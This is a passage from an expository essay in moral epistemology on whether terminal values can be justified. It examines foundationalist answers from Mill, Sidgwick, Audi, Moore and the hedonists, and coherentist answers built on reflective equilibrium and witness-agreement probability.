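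## Values said to need no further justification

Anyone who says that pleasure or friendship is valuable in itself is proposing that justification can stop there. Such a value has to support other values, as the badness of pain supports taking an aspirin, and there must be some basis for accepting it that does not come from another value. Without that basis it is a bare assumption, and, as Sextus Empiricus objected, an opponent may assume the opposite with equal right.

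Even if no other value justifies a terminal value, something that is not a value may give us reason to accept it. Philosophers have looked for such a reason in what people desire, in what is evident to anyone who understands it, in what seems good when we imagine it existing alone, and in what pleasure and pain feel like.

The American philosopher Laurence BonJour raised a dilemma for proposals of this kind in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). He was writing about beliefs based on perception, but the argument carries over to values. Suppose a hedonist thinks she needs no further reason to believe that pleasure is good, because this belief has a special feature F, such as self-evidence. BonJour would have her argue as follows:

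1. The belief that pleasure is good has feature F.
2. Beliefs with feature F are likely to be true.
3. So the belief that pleasure is good is likely to be true.

If she has reasons to accept both premises, her belief rests on those reasons and is not basic. If she has none, then for all she can tell F has nothing to do with truth, and she might as well have ended her justification at a different belief.

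She can give up the word "basic" without undermining her position if her reasons for premise 2 are not themselves evaluative. She would then have to justify ordinary facts rather than values. But she can't support premise 2 by observing that beliefs with F usually pick out the right values, because she would already need to know which values are right.

### Mill's argument from desire

Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), argues that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. Just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, he says, the only evidence that anything is desirable is that people desire it. Each person desires his own happiness, so each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together. He then argues that people never desire anything else for its own sake.

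The English philosopher G. E. Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), found the fallacy in Mill's step from "desired" to "desirable" so obvious that he wondered how Mill had missed it. "Visible" means "able to be seen", but "desirable" means "worth desiring". Crowds used to gather eagerly for public executions, which proves that people can desire to watch an execution but not that it is worth watching.

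This objection is fatal if Mill's argument is a deduction. But Mill had already conceded that ultimate ends cannot be proved in the ordinary sense. He claimed only that there is a "larger meaning of the word proof", in which one may offer considerations that lead the intellect to accept or reject a doctrine. On this reading, desire is evidence of what is desirable, as sight is evidence of what is there. Sight is still evidence even though it can mislead, as when a straight stick looks bent in water. In the same way, the crowds at the scaffold do not refute the claim that desire is evidence.

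On this reading, Mill avoids the fallacy but faces BonJour's objection, because he needs a reason to think that what people desire for its own sake is likely to be good. We can check what we see by touch, but we can check a desire only against other desires or against some view about what is good. Mill does not treat everything people will as evidence of value. He observes that people go on willing things from habit after they have stopped desiring them, and says that what results from habit "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good". He may be right, but psychological study of desire and habit could not show that only desire indicates value. The two are also hard to separate in Mill's own examples. A miser first wants money for what it buys and comes to want it for itself by long association, and Mill counts the money as part of the miser's happiness.

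The rest of Mill's argument has separate problems. Ann's desire for her own happiness and Ben's desire for his are not evidence that anyone desires the happiness of both. Mill also treats the claim that people desire only happiness as a matter of observation, but he says that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are strictly two names for the same psychological fact. If they are, no observation could have counted against the claim.

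### Sidgwick's four tests

"Whatever we desire we are apt to pronounce desirable," warns Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. If he is right, the fact that something looks desirable may tell us only that we want it. He thought that ethics had to start from self-evident principles instead, and he set four conditions that a proposition must meet to have the highest degree of certainty available:

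1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still appears self-evident after careful reflection.
3. It is consistent with everything else we accept as self-evident.
4. Other people do not deny it.

Reflection is necessary because people can mistake habit or strong feeling for insight. In Sidgwick's example, a well-brought-up person sees what is polite as immediately and clearly as what is right, and it takes some thought to realise that rules of politeness rest only on the custom of polite society. The third condition is stricter than it looks, because when two principles conflict, at least one needs an exception, and a principle with exceptions may no longer seem self-evident to anyone.

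Sidgwick bases the condition about agreement on the idea that truth is the same for all minds. If someone denies what I affirm, one of us is wrong, and if I have no more reason to suspect that he is mistaken than that I am, comparing the two judgements makes me temporarily neutral. Sidgwick says he alternates between affirming the proposition when he considers it and being neutral when he remembers his opponent.

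Ordinary moral rules are poor candidates for values that need no further justification. *Sidgwick's Philosophical Intuitions* summarizes Sidgwick's objection that the rules are unclear, or disputed once they are clear, or in conflict with one another. For example, nearly everyone agrees that one should tell the truth, but people disagree about whether a doctor must tell it to a frightened patient. Sidgwick reports that neither "I ought to speak the truth" nor "I ought to keep my promises" is self-evident to him, however true they may be.

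He thinks that a few more abstract principles pass:

- *Justice.* It cannot be right for A to treat B in a way in which it would be wrong for B to treat A merely because they are two different people.
- *Prudence.* A smaller present good is not to be preferred to a greater future one, allowing for differences in certainty.
- *Benevolence.* One ought not to prefer one's own lesser good to the greater good of another.

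Sidgwick finds the second and third principles as self-evident as the axiom that equals added to equals make equals. But these principles concern how to distribute good between people and times, and leave open what is good. Prudence gives a man reason to accept ten minutes of pain at the dentist's today to avoid two days of toothache next month only if he already counts pain as bad. Someone who valued suffering could follow the same principle by cancelling the appointment. Sidgwick himself says that the principle of prudence fits any interpretation of a person's good, and that it seems to have no logical connection with the claim that pleasure is the sole ultimate good.

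Sidgwick accepted hedonism, and it is clear enough to meet his first condition. But Moore, his former student, rejected it after much reflection, and Sidgwick had no obvious reason to suspect error in Moore's mind more than in his own. Hedonism therefore cannot have the certainty of an axiom under Sidgwick's own fourth condition. Frankena's long list of intrinsic goods has the same problem, since every hedonist disputes most of it.

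Whether Sidgwick can answer BonJour depends on what the four conditions are for. If a belief is justified *because* it coheres with our other beliefs and people agree on it, then it rests on those facts. Sidgwick seems instead to use the conditions only to remove sources of error. He says that a person who accepts a proposition only because everyone else does has no self-evidence for it at all, and he calls the absence of disagreement a "negative condition". On this account, we still have to ask why a proposition that appears self-evident after meeting the conditions is likely to be true.

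Scholars disagree about how Henry Sidgwick justifies utilitarianism. According to *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology* (Skelton, 2010), John Rawls reads him as relying entirely on how well the theory explains and fits common-sense morality, while Peter Singer reads him as relying on self-evident propositions. If Rawls is right, Sidgwick never proposed a point at which justification stops.

### Understanding as a justification

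Robert Audi, an American philosopher who revived intuitionism in ethics, defines self-evidence more modestly. In *The Good in the Right* (2004), he calls a truth self-evident if adequately understanding it is enough to justify believing it, and believing it on the basis of that understanding is enough to know it.

Self-evident truths need not be obvious on this definition. For example, if nobody had ever had a sibling, nobody would have had a first cousin. Most people need a moment to see this, so they understand the sentence before they believe it. Someone can therefore deny a self-evident truth, and disagreement counts less against a claim's self-evidence than it did on Sidgwick's view. Audi can also regard it as self-evident that a promise gives one *some* reason to keep it, a claim that avoids the conflicts between exceptionless rules.

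Understanding is enough in the case of cousins because a cousin is by definition the child of a parent's sibling. We don't seem to have a similar explanation for "pleasure is good in itself". Conee imagines a child whose elders despise pleasure, keep him completely ignorant of it, and never let him feel any. They teach him the concept of intrinsic goodness with examples they approve of, such as hard work and perseverance in misfortune. If this is possible, pleasure is not part of what "intrinsically good" means. Moore also held that claims about what is good in itself are never true by definition. Audi accepts this, but thinks that understanding can justify belief in truths that do not follow from definitions.

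The argument then depends on what counts as "adequate" understanding. Audi requires more than the ability to parse a sentence, since one also has to be able to apply the proposition to cases, see what follows from it and tell it apart from similar claims. A hedonist and a pluralist can both do all of this with "knowledge is good in itself" and still disagree about whether it is true. If we say that the hedonist's understanding must be inadequate because she fails to see that the proposition is true, we are using the disputed value to decide who understands it. If we allow that both understand it, Audi's account implies that the hedonist has a justification for believing it, provided that it really is self-evident. Neither of them can establish that it is self-evident by improving their understanding of it.

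### Moore's worlds without observers

Disputes about terminal values often get mixed up with disputes about consequences. Someone who calls knowledge good may be thinking of medicine, and someone who calls beauty good may be thinking of how much people enjoy it. Moore tried to separate these questions by asking whether a universe containing only the thing being judged would be good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005, revised 2025) connects this "method of isolation" with his view that intrinsic value depends only on a thing's intrinsic properties. If nothing else exists, relations to other things can't influence the verdict.

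Moore's best-known use of it, in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica*, answers Sidgwick's remark that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature that no human being could possibly contemplate. Moore asks us to imagine the most beautiful world we can, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in exquisite proportion, and then the ugliest, "simply one heap of filth". No human being will ever see either. He thinks it is still better that the beautiful world should exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could produce nothing better. If so, something besides human experience is good in itself. Moore admitted that the beautiful world would be better with people in it to enjoy it. Elsewhere in the book he called the value of unseen beauty negligible compared with the value of being conscious of beauty, but the argument needs only a very small difference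 in value between the two worlds.

In *Is the esse of intrinsic value percipi?* (2000), Sprigge gives the hedonist's reply to Moore. He suggests that Moore was picturing the beautiful world together with a mind that enjoys it, without realizing it. When Sprigge tries to see things outside experience as intrinsically valuable, as others do, he finds himself imagining them as having an attraction that he believes only pleasant experience can have.

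This reply moves too quickly from how a thought feels to what it is about. A person can imagine an empty beach without imagining anyone standing on it. Sprigge draws this distinction himself later in the paper. He says that if he works to stop a new road through beautiful countryside, it is because he finds the idea of the damage painful, but he is trying to prevent the damage, not anybody's pain. By the same reasoning, Moore's idea of the beautiful world may be pleasant to think about without being about pleasure.

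The hedonist can still say that the pleasure of imagining a scene distorts our judgment of it, even if that pleasure isn't part of the scene. Sprigge thinks that when we imagine a situation vividly, we attribute to it qualities that belong to our idea of it. This is a serious worry about the method, but it doesn't favour hedonism, because a hedonist who imagines a universe containing only pleasure presumably finds the idea attractive and would have to discount her own judgment for the same reason. Conee also argues that the beauty objection fails to refute hedonism.

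The method would also miss anything worth valuing for its own sake because of its relations to other things, if such things exist. For example, some people value the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, and they value it for its own sake because of its history. In a universe that contained only the pen, it would have no history and would be an ordinary pen. Tucker's *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness* (2017) defends the Moorean view that intrinsic value "persists in isolation" and argues that the pen and similar examples fail by the standards of the philosophers who offer them.

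Moore thought that isolation helps us ask the right question, but that we must answer it by intuition, and he did not think the method justified the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he considered intuition fallible, since any way of arriving at a true proposition can also lead to a false one. It also reports that critics such as Alasdair MacIntyre have been troubled by his bald claims that things are obvious. When Moore says it is obvious that love and the appreciation of beauty are the greatest goods, he gives no reason to think that what seems obvious to him is likely to be true. BonJour's charge of arbitrariness applies to him more directly than to Sidgwick, who at least said how one might discover that an intuition was mistaken.

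### Knowing that pain is bad by feeling it

It might be easier to show that a value needs no further justification if we only had to examine our own experience. *Introspective hedonism*, a bibliography, uses its title as the name for the view that we can know the intrinsic value of pleasant and unpleasant experiences directly by introspection. Its entries include Sharon Hewitt Rawlette's *The Feeling of Value* (2016) and two papers by Martin Dimitrov, one on direct acquaintance with intrinsic value (2024) and one on an "evaluative qualia theory" of pleasure and displeasure (2025). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red.

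Rawlette holds that goodness and badness are felt qualities. On her view, when a man burns his hand, the badness of the pain is part of what he feels, not something he infers from the sensation. We would then know the badness of pain in the way we know the redness of an afterimage, and it makes little sense to suggest that an afterimage might only seem red.

Joe Carlsmith, in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022), considers the further argument that this access puts pleasure and pain on firmer ground than every other candidate value, and thinks it is a bad one. He begins with people who believe that the value of pleasure is something over and above pleasure itself. It is hard to see how they could use the argument, since direct access to pleasure need not include access to this additional value.

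The main objection to Rawlette is that feeling pain reveals only that we dislike it, not that it is bad. A woman with a migraine knows by introspection that her head throbs and that she badly wants it to stop. Calling the pain bad seems to add something, for instance that other people have a reason to help her. A nihilist with a migraine could agree with the rest of her description and still deny that the pain is bad. Rawlette replies that the dislike and the badness are not two separate things.

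One answer to the nihilist is that his idea of badness could only have come from pain. Sprigge argues for this from Hume's principle that every idea comes from some impression, claiming that only pleasure and pain could have given us the ideas of good and bad. Conee's child seems to be a counterexample, because he has the idea of intrinsic goodness but has never felt pleasure. Sprigge could reply that the child has only learned which things his elders tell him to pursue. But even if Sprigge is right about where the ideas came from, it doesn't follow that they apply to pleasure and pain, just as conjuring tricks aren't magic even though people may well have got the idea of magic from them.

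Sprigge's other argument is that pain necessarily repels us. He finds it absurd that a species could seek out its own pain and avoid its own pleasure. He does not think the connection between pain and avoidance is true by definition, since feeling pain is distinct from trying to end it. He also argues that apparent exceptions are not real ones. The masochist's pain is part of a larger experience that is pleasant as a whole. Patients who say after brain surgery that they still have their pain but no longer mind it have a sensation that used to be painful but no longer is. He concludes that pleasure and pain influence the will in the way objective value would have to.

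If this is right, it helps with Sextus's complaint, because nobody can in practice adopt the opposite attitude to his own pain. But he can still *believe* the opposite, as when a penitent who thinks he deserves his suffering wants it to stop but judges it good that it continues. Sprigge has shown at most that pain gives everyone a motive to avoid it, and the man threatened by the evil demon also had a strong motive. Sprigge sees little difference between a thing that commands us and a thing that we cannot know without desiring it, but anyone who distinguishes motives from justifications will think the difference is large.

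In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu answers BonJour's dilemma more directly than anyone else discussed here. He offers a reason to trust the feeling, and is careful that this reason is not itself a value. His "Reliability Argument" starts from the idea that the reliability of a process is the proportion of the beliefs it produces that are true. If 954 of the 1,000 beliefs a process has produced are true, and we know nothing else about the next one, we should give it a probability of 0.954. He recognises that we cannot measure this for moral beliefs without assuming which of them are true, but we can measure it for other beliefs that the same process produces. Introspection is very reliable about what experience is like, for example that sounds have volume. He claims that we also learn by introspection that pleasure is good. We should therefore trust introspection about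 pleasure, just as Galileo could trust his telescope about Jupiter's moons because it showed distant things on earth accurately.

He adds that no other source of moral belief has earned such trust. People have disagreed throughout history even about whether genocide is permissible, so most ways of forming moral beliefs must produce many errors (he also appeals to evolution). He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing.

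This argument has the right structure for a stopping point. The belief that pleasure is good is not basic in BonJour's sense, but it rests on a track record that a nihilist could accept. The weak step is the claim that introspection shows pleasure to be *good*. Galileo's telescope had shown ships and towers accurately, and moons reflect light as those objects do, so its record supported what it showed of moons. Introspection has shown us that sounds are loud and itches are distracting, but its record contains no value that we could confirm independently. An objector who thinks that a migraine reveals only dislike can accept all 1,000 beliefs and deny that "pain is bad" comes from the same process.

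Sinhababu also proposes that pleasure and goodness are identical, as water and H₂O are, because this is the simplest explanation of why introspection finds goodness only in pleasure. Anyone who introspects pleasure would then be introspecting goodness. But they might never learn that it was goodness, just as people drank water for thousands of years without learning that it was H₂O. And if we accept the identity because introspection finds goodness only in pleasure, we can't then use the identity to support that claim about introspection.

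This makes the essay's second argument, the "Universality Argument", important. Sinhababu defines a good thing as one that should please every possible being capable of moral feeling. He says a thing *should* please someone if it makes their pleasure accurate, as seeing a triangle is accurate when there is a triangle there. The causes of pleasure and the things cultures approve of vary, so neither can make pleasure accurate for all possible beings. He suggests that a feeling can represent its object by being the same as it, as a quotation represents the words it repeats. Pleasure then represents pleasure for everyone, and he concludes that pleasure is goodness.

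The argument does not rely on introspection, so it avoids the circularity. But it uses this kind of accuracy because doing so gives a universal answer, and a nihilist will say that there may be no universal answer. He can also accept that pleasure resembles pleasure and ask why it should matter to him whether his feelings resemble their objects.

Both of Sinhababu's arguments apply to every pleasure, including a concentration camp guard's enjoyment of the music that prisoners play for him. Sprigge lists this case among the objections to hedonism, because many people believe that such pleasures are bad in themselves, not just in their effects. Sinhababu can consistently reply that this belief comes from one of the unreliable processes. But someone who is more confident that the guard's pleasure is bad than that introspection reveals value will instead reject the claim about introspection.

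### Having a justification and showing it

William Alston and other foundationalists gave a general answer to BonJour, distinguishing between *having* a justification and being able to *show* that one has it. A three-year-old who sees a dog in the garden is justified in believing that a dog is there, even though she can't argue that her eyes are reliable and may not have the concept of reliability. A philosopher might construct BonJour's two-premise argument to show that her belief is justified, but her belief can be justified without it. If this is right, a belief can be both basic and non-arbitrary, because it has a feature that indicates truth, whether or not the believer knows that it does.

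In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, the fifth chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore draws a related distinction between a reason why something is true and a reason for believing it. He says that his intuition is his reason for denying that pleasure is the only good, but he does not claim that this fact about his mind makes hedonism false: "It is untrue, because it is untrue, and there is no other reason." The distinction does not, however, explain why an intuition is a good reason for believing anything.

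BonJour offers a counterexample to foundationalists who think a basic belief can be justified by a feature the believer is unaware of. A man called Norman has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance, but no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. The power leads him to believe that the President is in New York. The belief is true, but he has no evidence for it, and BonJour thinks he is irrational to hold it. By the same reasoning, it would presumably be irrational to trust intuitions about value that were as reliable as Norman's clairvoyance but just as mysterious to the people who have them.

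Alston's side can reply that Norman has a reason to be suspicious, because people do not ordinarily find themselves knowing where the President is. The child's situation is different, since seeing is an ordinary way of finding things out and nobody around her disputes that there is a dog. Value judgments seem to fall between these cases. Judging that pain is bad is about as ordinary as seeing a dog, but judging that unseen beauty is good, or that only pleasure is, puts one at odds with people who have thought about it just as carefully. In those disputes, the distinction between having a justification and being able to show it is less reassuring, because a hedonist may have a justification she can't show, but so may a pluralist, and each knows this about the other.

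BonJour himself gave up coherentism for foundationalism in the late 1990s. He came to think that a person can compare a belief about a conscious experience directly with the experience, and so has a reason for the belief that is not another belief. A man with a burnt hand can make this comparison for his belief that it hurts. He can make it for his belief that the pain is bad only if the badness is part of the experience, and Rawlette and the nihilist disagree about whether it is.

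## Justifying values by how they support one another

Before he turned to foundationalism, BonJour gave the opposite answer to his dilemma. In 1985 he thought it ruled out any stopping point for justification, and he concluded that beliefs must justify one another. If the same holds for values, nobody has to find a terminal value that is justified independently of other values. The values of friendship and honesty could each count in favour of the other, and both could explain why betrayal is bad. Sextus Empiricus would call this a circle. Coherentists answer that it looks circular only to people who think each belief must get its justification from an earlier one.

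### Adjusting principles and judgements

In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what justifies the rules of logic. He answered that we drop a rule if it permits an inference we are unwilling to accept, and drop an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Rawls applied this idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its goal reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A teaching handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), separates three uses of the term: a state of a person's beliefs, a method of reaching that state, and a theory of what justifies those beliefs, which someone can reject while still using the method.

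The method has roughly four steps:

1. Collect one's *considered judgements*, the ones a person makes when she is reasonably well informed, calm, and has nothing to gain or lose from the answer. They may concern single cases or be quite general.
2. Look for principles that fit these judgements, explain them and extend to new cases.
3. Where a principle conflicts with a judgement, change whichever of them seems less credible on reflection.
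4. Consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology, and keep adjusting until everything agrees.

Someone who skips the fourth step and makes only small corrections reaches a *narrow* equilibrium. Norman Daniels, an American philosopher, did much to develop the *wide* version. In an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he says that we have reached equilibrium when we are no longer inclined to revise any part, because together the parts have the highest credibility for us. Any starting judgement can be revised along the way. Rawls treated even our convictions against racial discrimination and religious intolerance as "provisional fixed points".

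Suppose Nora, who goes fishing at weekends, starts with the principle that only pleasure and pain matter for their own sake, whoever feels them. She also judges that a man whose wife and friends secretly despise him is badly off, even if he is happy and never finds out, and that hooking a fish for sport does no harm.

Nora's principle implies that nothing is wrong with the despised man's life, since he enjoys it. She wonders whether she has been assuming that he will learn the truth one day, but she still thinks his life is going badly when she stipulates that he won't. She is surer of this judgment than of the principle, so she revises the principle. She now thinks that really being loved matters for its own sake, as pleasure and pain do.

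Nora's judgement about fishing conflicts with the new principle only if fish feel pain, which is a question of fact. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) introduces a paper in which Manuel Cordes makes the general point that a principle matches a judgement about a case only with the help of empirical beliefs about the case, so new evidence can force a change in someone's moral views. His example is a principle of British law against re-examining cases, which came to conflict with people's moral convictions once DNA testing was available. Nora reads some biology and comes to think that fish probably do feel pain. She could restrict her principle to human beings, but she is certain that it is wrong to kick a dog, and she can't find a difference between the dog's pain and the fish's that would justify treating them differently. She also notices that she stood to lose a hobby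 if she judged fishing to be wrong. She gives up her judgement about fishing and may also stop fishing.

If someone now asks Nora why being loved is valuable in itself, she can reply that its value explains what is wrong with the despised man's life and fits her other beliefs. But the same procedure could have led to a different result. A convinced hedonist would have kept the original principle and concluded that the man is doing well.

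Daniels added an *independence constraint*, which requires background theories to have some support besides the judgements on which the principles already rest. This prevents a kind of cheating that may be unintentional. If Nora had believed that fish feel no pain only because she was sure that fishing was harmless, citing that belief to support a principle that permits fishing would add nothing to her original judgement. Michael DePaul thinks the constraint is unnecessary, because someone who made up her background beliefs to suit her moral judgements would not be following the method.

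### Support without a first premise

Coherentists hold that a whole set of beliefs has or lacks justification, and that a single belief is justified by belonging to a set whose members fit together well. The members must be consistent, and some should also explain others or make them more probable. "Pain is bad" and "Lisbon is in Portugal" are consistent, but neither supports the other in these ways. On this view, the regress arises only if justification is *linear*, so that no belief can help to justify one that comes before it in the series. Nora would be guilty of premise circularity if she argued that love is valuable because betrayal is bad, and then that betrayal is bad because love is valuable, but coherentists say that she is not doing this.

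The argument for Nora's values then has premises about how her beliefs relate to one another, for example that her principle explains her judgement about the despised man. Someone who shares none of her values can check whether it does. The conclusion that she is justified is not among these premises, so the argument avoids premise circularity.

It does need the further premise that beliefs which cohere this well are likely to be true. BonJour recognised in 1985 that his dilemma for basic beliefs has a counterpart here, since one can ask why coherence should have anything to do with truth. He answered that if a system of beliefs keeps receiving observations from outside and still stays coherent for a long time, it is probably coherent because it describes the world correctly. A system that received nothing from outside could stay coherent however false it was. Nora's moral judgements would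 have to serve as the observations, and a hedonist or a nihilist disputes that they can.

Some philosophers who use reflective equilibrium read it as a modest foundationalism rather than a form of coherentism, because a principle influences the outcome only if it persuades the person judging, and her judgements count at the start simply because she holds them. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, examine the main objections to the method and argue that one version can survive them all but does not imply coherentism. In this version, coherence is necessary but not sufficient for justification, because a commitment is justified only if it ends up in the equilibrium, and starting commitments must also have some credibility of their own.

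### Ends that support other ends

Nora's equilibrium consists of beliefs *about* what is valuable. Some philosophers apply the same idea directly to what people pursue. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey argued that we find out what an end is worth partly by finding out what it takes to reach it. He borrowed a comic story by Charles Lamb about the discovery of roast pork. After a house burns down with pigs inside, the owners scorch their fingers on the meat, lick them and like the taste. From then on, they build houses, shut pigs inside and burn the houses down. Dewey thought there would be nothing absurd about this if ends had their value entirely apart from the means.

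The story works because the owners also want somewhere to live. The pork still tastes as good to them, but they no longer think it is worth losing their homes for. So Dewey shows that people can rationally revise an end in light of their other ends, without appealing to anything more ultimate. But a hedonist can accept the whole story and say that the owners are weighing the pleasure of eating pork against the misery of sleeping outdoors, without ever questioning the value of pleasure.

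Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) describes another way of revising ends. Suppose a violinist wants to make music and to be a good father, but touring keeps him away from his children. Richardson suggests that, instead of deciding which end matters more, he could *specify* one of them by adding details about how, when or with whom he will pursue it. "Making music" might become "playing quartets with friends in town". This must still count as making music, and the added details must be relevant to the original end. Playing quartets is itself making music, not a means to it, so Hume's claim that reason only finds means does not describe what the violinist has done.

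There are usually many ways to specify an end, and Richardson chooses the one that makes the person's ends fit together best. This explains how someone can deliberate about final ends without measuring them all on one scale. But the violinist assumed from the start that music and fatherhood were both worthwhile. Someone who doubted the value of music would learn from his reasoning only that music can be made to fit with having children.

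David Schmidtz's *Choosing Ends* (1994) goes further by explaining how people acquire new final ends. A school-leaver who wants to settle on a career may do so by coming to care about something, perhaps nursing, and after a few years she cares about her patients for their own sake. Schmidtz calls an end like settling on a career *maieutic*, from the Greek word for midwifery, because one achieves it by acquiring other ends. Nursing is now a final end for her, yet she had a reason to make it one. The new ends can also support the original one. A person who wants to go on living has a reason to find things to live for, and these then give her a reason to go on living.

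But a reason to *have* an end is not always a reason to think the end worthwhile. The evil demon's threat gave nobody a reason to think him good. Similarly, a lonely young man who needs something to live for might find it by joining a violent gang. To explain why nursing is the better choice, we would need to appeal to something else he values or ought to value, such as the lives of the people the gang attacks.

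The most thorough rejections of terminal values come from Anthony Weston, in *Between Means and Ends* (1992) and earlier work on the environment, and from James Harold, in *Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Value* (2005). They think that asking why something matters never leads to a value at which the questions stop. If we ask a woman why she values a wood near her home, she may mention the birds, the quiet and her childhood. If we ask why those matter, she will mention other things, and eventually she may mention the wood again. Holists like Weston therefore reject Tanner's claim that moral thinking needs the idea of intrinsic value. On their view, we can explain why anything matters by describing how it relates to other things that matter.

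The claim that no value is purely terminal may mean that a thing's *worth* always comes from its relations to other valuable things. If these relations are purely instrumental, the holist has only a larger version of the ring of work, food and health, in which the relations alone did not determine whether anything was good or bad. The claim may instead mean that the *justification* for valuing a thing always involves other values. This is more plausible, and it lets the woman say that the wood has some worth of its own, as long as she does not claim to know this independently of everything else she cares about. Holism about justification is therefore compatible with terminal values as earlier sections defined them.

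Amit (2018), in *Rational Desire and Organic Holism of Justification*, defends a holism with a more limited aim. He asks what makes an end valuable from the agent's own point of view, rather than merely desired. A man who no longer enjoys cigarettes may still find himself buying a pack, though he sees no reason to. When he spends a holiday with his parents, he can say that he values his family. Amit came to think that valuable human ends are justified by other valuable ends. This may well be the best use of holism about ends, because it describes how valuing something differs from having an urge. It does not show that what the man values is worth valuing, and Amit expressly leaves that question aside when he defines a valuable end.

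### Many coherent sets

Nora gave up a principle to save a judgement, and the hedonist does the reverse. Both end up with consistent beliefs that explain one another. If coherence is all that justification requires, both are justified, and so is anyone else whose values fit together. Rawls admitted that the course of someone's reflections may affect the principles she ends up with, so Nora herself might have remained a hedonist if she had considered the cases in a different order.

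The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon replies that we need not say that everyone in equilibrium is justified. When two people disagree, he recommends finding where their reasoning diverged. They may have started from different judgements, considered different principles or resolved a conflict differently, and one may decide that the other chose better. If neither does, Scanlon accepts that two conflicting views can be equally justified. That may be tolerable in politics, where people can sometimes agree on a policy for different reasons. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether only pleasure is good in itself, because she could be equally justified in believing or denying it.

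How often the method leads to different results is partly a mathematical question. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a formal model in which an agent has a set of commitments and a theory that tries to systematise them. The agent alternately adjusts the theory and the commitments to raise an overall score, which is higher when the theory is more systematic, when it accounts for the commitments better, and when the commitments stay closer to the initial ones.

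Andreas Freivogel ran a large simulation study with this model, which Brun and colleagues summarise. Agents who started from the same commitments usually reached the same result, even when they made different choices along the way. Agents who started from different commitments did so much more rarely, but the method still brought them closer together. Pairs of agents were far more often incompatible at the start than at the end, and there were far fewer possible equilibria than possible starting positions. So reaching equilibrium cannot justify every view.

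This is good evidence against the charge that anything goes, but it does not show that the surviving views are more likely to be true. All the agents use the same scoring rule, and a rule that rewards simple theories will lead them all towards simple theories. If the truth about value is as complicated as Frankena's long list suggests, the rule would increase agreement while moving the agents further from the truth.

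In another simulation, Bert Baumgaertner and Charles Lassiter let agents see how others had classified the same cases. The more connected the agents were, the more likely they were to settle on the same principle. This agreement is easily explained without assuming that the principle is true, since each agent treated the others' decisions as precedents.

Folke Tersman, whose paper is in the same 2025 collection, tries to limit divergence at the start. He argues that if people as well placed as I am reject one of my judgements, I should leave it out because it should not count as a considered judgement. This resembles Sidgwick's fourth condition and has a similar drawback when applied to terminal values. Nora would have to set aside her judgement about the despised man, and the hedonist would have to set aside the claim that only pleasure matters, so both would have fewer judgements to help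 them decide between their theories. Tersman concedes that starting from fewer judgements makes a unique result less likely.

### Agreeing witnesses

Richard Brandt, an American philosopher, objected in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that a person's initial confidence in her moral judgements may have nothing to do with how credible they are. If the judgements have no credibility to begin with, making them fit together cannot supply any, just as a novel can be coherent without being true. He later wrote that the method seems to be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices".

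Coherentists have an attractive answer that goes back to the American philosopher C. I. Lewis. Several witnesses may each be unreliable, but if they tell the same story without having spoken to one another, we should probably believe it. Their agreement can strongly justify the story even though each report alone gives it little support.

A calculation shows when this works. Suppose that the probability of some claim is 0.1 before anyone reports on it, so the odds in its favour are 1 to 9. A witness then reports that it is true. The strength of this report as evidence is its *likelihood ratio*:

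L = P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false).

If the reports are independent, we multiply the odds by L for each one. Suppose each report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Odds of 1 to 9 then become 3 to 9 after one report, a probability of 0.25, and 9 to 9 after two, a probability of 0.5. If the witnesses would say the same thing whether the claim was true or false, L is 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 9 however many of them agree.

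| Agreeing reports | L = 3 | L = 1.2 | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.118 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.138 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.187 | 0.1 |
| 13 | over 0.999 | 0.543 | 0.1 |

The middle column is encouraging for coherentists, because a report that is only slightly likelier if the claim is true has little effect alone, but thirteen such reports make the claim more likely than not. The last column supports Brandt, since agreement can increase the credibility that reports already have but cannot create it. The reports must also be independent. If the second witness only repeats what the first one told her, the probability stays at 0.25. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and separately Erik Olsson, proved that even when witnesses are independent and fairly reliable, no measure of coherence can guarantee that more coherence means a higher probability.

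To apply the calculation to values, suppose the claim is that pain is bad in itself, and the reports are people's considered judgements that it is. L is then how many times more likely people are to make this judgement if pain is bad than if it isn't. We can explain how a burglary would lead to testimony, through light, eyesight and memory, and why there would probably have been no such testimony without it. But natural selection can explain the judgement about pain equally well whether or not pain is bad, since animals that mind being injured tend to survive in either case. If this is the whole explanation, L is 1, and even universal agreement doesn't change the probability that pain is bad. Shared ancestry would also explain why so many people agree, so their judgements are not independent.

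(There is a technical difficulty too. If pain is bad, it may be bad necessarily, and then "if pain were not bad" describes something impossible. One can still interpret L as comparing what someone unsure about pain should expect on each hypothesis, but its size will then depend on her views about where value judgements come from.)

Using only considered judgements is sensible, but it raises L only if those judgements have some connection to the truth. Careful thought also seems to remove less distortion than one would like. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of moral cases influenced professional philosophers' verdicts, and that neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect.

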